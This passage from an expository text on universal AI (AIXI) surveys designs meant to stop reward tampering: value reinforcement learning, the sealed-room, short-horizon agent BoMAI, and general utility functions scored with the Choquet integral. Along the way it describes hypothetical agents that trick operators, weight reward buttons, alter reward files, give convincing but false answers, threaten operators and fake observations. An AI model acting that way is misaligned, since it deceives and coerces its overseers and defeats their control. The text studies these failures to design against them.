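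That condition matters most. Suppose the robot is unsure whether the operator values a tidy laboratory or a quiet one. It can score 0.6 on the tidy scale by working hard, or 1 on the quiet scale by doing nothing. If the evidence rule treats her statements as true, the robot can raise its expected value from 0.6 to nearly 1 by tricking her into saying that she prefers quiet. To prevent this, someone has to write a rule that gives no weight to statements the robot obtained by trickery.

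Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, use the reward signal itself as evidence about the utility function. They remove the incentive to tamper by restricting the actions the agent may take. The restriction depends only on the agent's beliefs, so nobody has to list the forbidden actions. Roughly, the rewards the agent predicts for an action must agree with what it believes about the utility function. Suppose the robot expects an untidy laboratory to be worth about 0.2, but predicts a reward of 1 if it leaves the mess and puts a weight on the button. The two values don't match, so it isn't allowed to use the weight.

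The protection depends on those beliefs being right. If the robot starts out thinking that a pressed button is itself valuable, the high reward matches its expectations and the restriction doesn't block it. Cohen's essay raises a more general objection to replacing reward with richer information, such as comparisons between actions. Any information people supply has to reach the agent through some physical process, and an agent that doesn't already know how the world works must consider the possibility that its goal is just to control that process.

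### A sealed room and a short horizon

A further proposal keeps the reward signal but makes outside power useless for raising it. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent called BoMAI, short for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who gives the rewards. The agent acts in episodes, and in each one it tries to maximize only that episode's reward. The episode ends when the operator opens the door to leave.

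The agent can affect the outside world only through the operator, and only after he has left. By then the agent has received all the reward it is designed to maximize, so a plan to take over the building or the world would come too late to increase that reward.

BoMAI still has to learn its task. In some episodes a human mentor chooses its actions, and the agent is more likely to ask for this help when it expects to learn more from the mentor. Cohen and colleagues proved that the probability of asking for help shrinks to zero, while the agent's reward eventually becomes at least as high as the mentor's. The proof assumes that the agent's hypotheses include both the true environment and the mentor's true policy.

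The agent must also come to believe that outside events can't affect its reward, but a false model may fit all the data. The reward might equal the number that the operator enters now, or the number that will be in a computer file next week. Both models make the same predictions as long as nobody alters the file, but the second gives the agent a reason to send someone to alter it. Cohen and colleagues therefore give less prior weight to models that need more memory. They assume that any sufficiently accurate model of the second kind needs more memory than the true model, because it has to keep track of more of the world.

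They proved that, given that assumption and a severe enough memory penalty, the agent will probably reach a point after which it always plans with a harmless model. Their evidence for the assumption is modest. Among the better programs on a public leaderboard of learning tasks, those for larger environments used more memory.

The theorem covers only the long run. For the period before that, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent will learn that an open door means no more reward well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. They also admit that BoMAI has a motive to give convincing answers, which may not be correct. They suggest that operators could ask it in a later episode for the best argument against its own proposal. BoMAI might even threaten the operator with some disaster outside. The operator could defeat the threat by doing nothing after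 leaving, since BoMAI could carry it out only through him.

Like AIXI, BoMAI is impossible to run, and its design excludes any task that requires planning beyond one episode. Cohen concedes in his essay that many people will want long-term agents and that setting up the sealed room properly would be an ordeal.

### AIXI with any utility function

Most of these proposals replace the reward sum with some other quantity. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, by Wyeth and Hutter, gives a general way to do this. The designer supplies a utility function *u* that assigns a number to every complete history of actions and percepts, so the percepts no longer need to contain a reward. The agent then chooses the policy with the highest expected utility under the universal mixture.

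The function has to be continuous, which means that events in the very distant future can make only a very small difference to the total. Otherwise, there may be no best policy. If an agent can press a button only once, and pressing it in cycle *t* is worth 1 − 1/*t*, waiting one more cycle is always better, just as the immortal worker always did better by postponing its holiday.

Programs that stop printing pose a harder problem. They describe only the beginning of a history, and a utility function defined on complete histories doesn't assign a value to such a fragment. The problem is easy to miss with ordinary rewards, because one can add up the rewards received so far. But a designer who uses a general utility function has to decide how to interpret the probability missing from the complete histories.

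If the missing probability means death, the designer has to assign a utility to each broken-off history. If it means ignorance of what comes next, Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, a way of averaging when probabilities don't add up to one. For utilities that are never negative, it is

$$\oint u \, d\nu = \int_0^\infty \nu(u \ge b)\, db$$

where $\nu(u \ge b)$ is the probability that the agent can definitely assign to a utility of at least *b*. In effect, the agent assumes that the missing probability goes to the worst possible continuation.

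For example, suppose a policy leads to a utility of 1 with probability 0.5 and a utility of 0.4 with probability 0.3, and the remaining 0.2 of the probability is missing. Suppose also that the lowest utility any continuation could have is 0.1.

| Treatment of the missing 0.2 | Value of the policy |
|---|---|
| Ignorance: assume the worst continuation, worth 0.1 | 0.64 |
| Death, which the designer values at 0 | 0.62 |
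| Death, which the designer values at 0.9 | 0.80 |
| Rescale the known probabilities to add up to one | 0.775 |

If rewards are never negative and can be 0, the Choquet integral of the discounted reward sum equals the recursive value function that Leike and Hutter used, so ordinary AIXI is a special case.

Assuming the worst doesn't always make an agent more cautious. In the perilous environment, where the only rewards are 1 and 2, the worst continuation still gives a reward of 1 per cycle. The risky policy is then worth 4/3, more than the safe policy's 1, whereas it would be worth only 2/3 if a broken-off history meant death.

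The Choquet integral also makes the value easier to approximate. Suppose a slow program prints something, and 0.1 of the missing probability moves to an outcome with a utility of 0.4. The pessimistic value rises from 0.64 to 0.67. It can't fall, because the agent had already assumed the worst outcome for that probability. If the designer instead values death at 0.9, the same change lowers the value from 0.80 to 0.75, so a program can't treat its current estimate as a lower limit. Wyeth and Hutter proved that if a program can approximate a continuous utility function from below, it can also approximate the Choquet value of the best policy from below. This result can help prove that AIXI*tl* converges to the ideal, depending on how strong its proof system is.

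Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that better computability is not a reason to be pessimistic. They suggest that someone might instead find a philosophically justified way to rescale the probabilities.

Their framework also doesn't prevent tampering by itself. A history contains only actions and percepts, so a designer who wants a tidy room has to express that goal in terms of camera images and other signals, which the agent may be able to fake. The goal-seeking agent that showed itself false observations has a utility function of this kind. The framework allows both that function and one that reflects human values, and it doesn't specify which the designer should choose.
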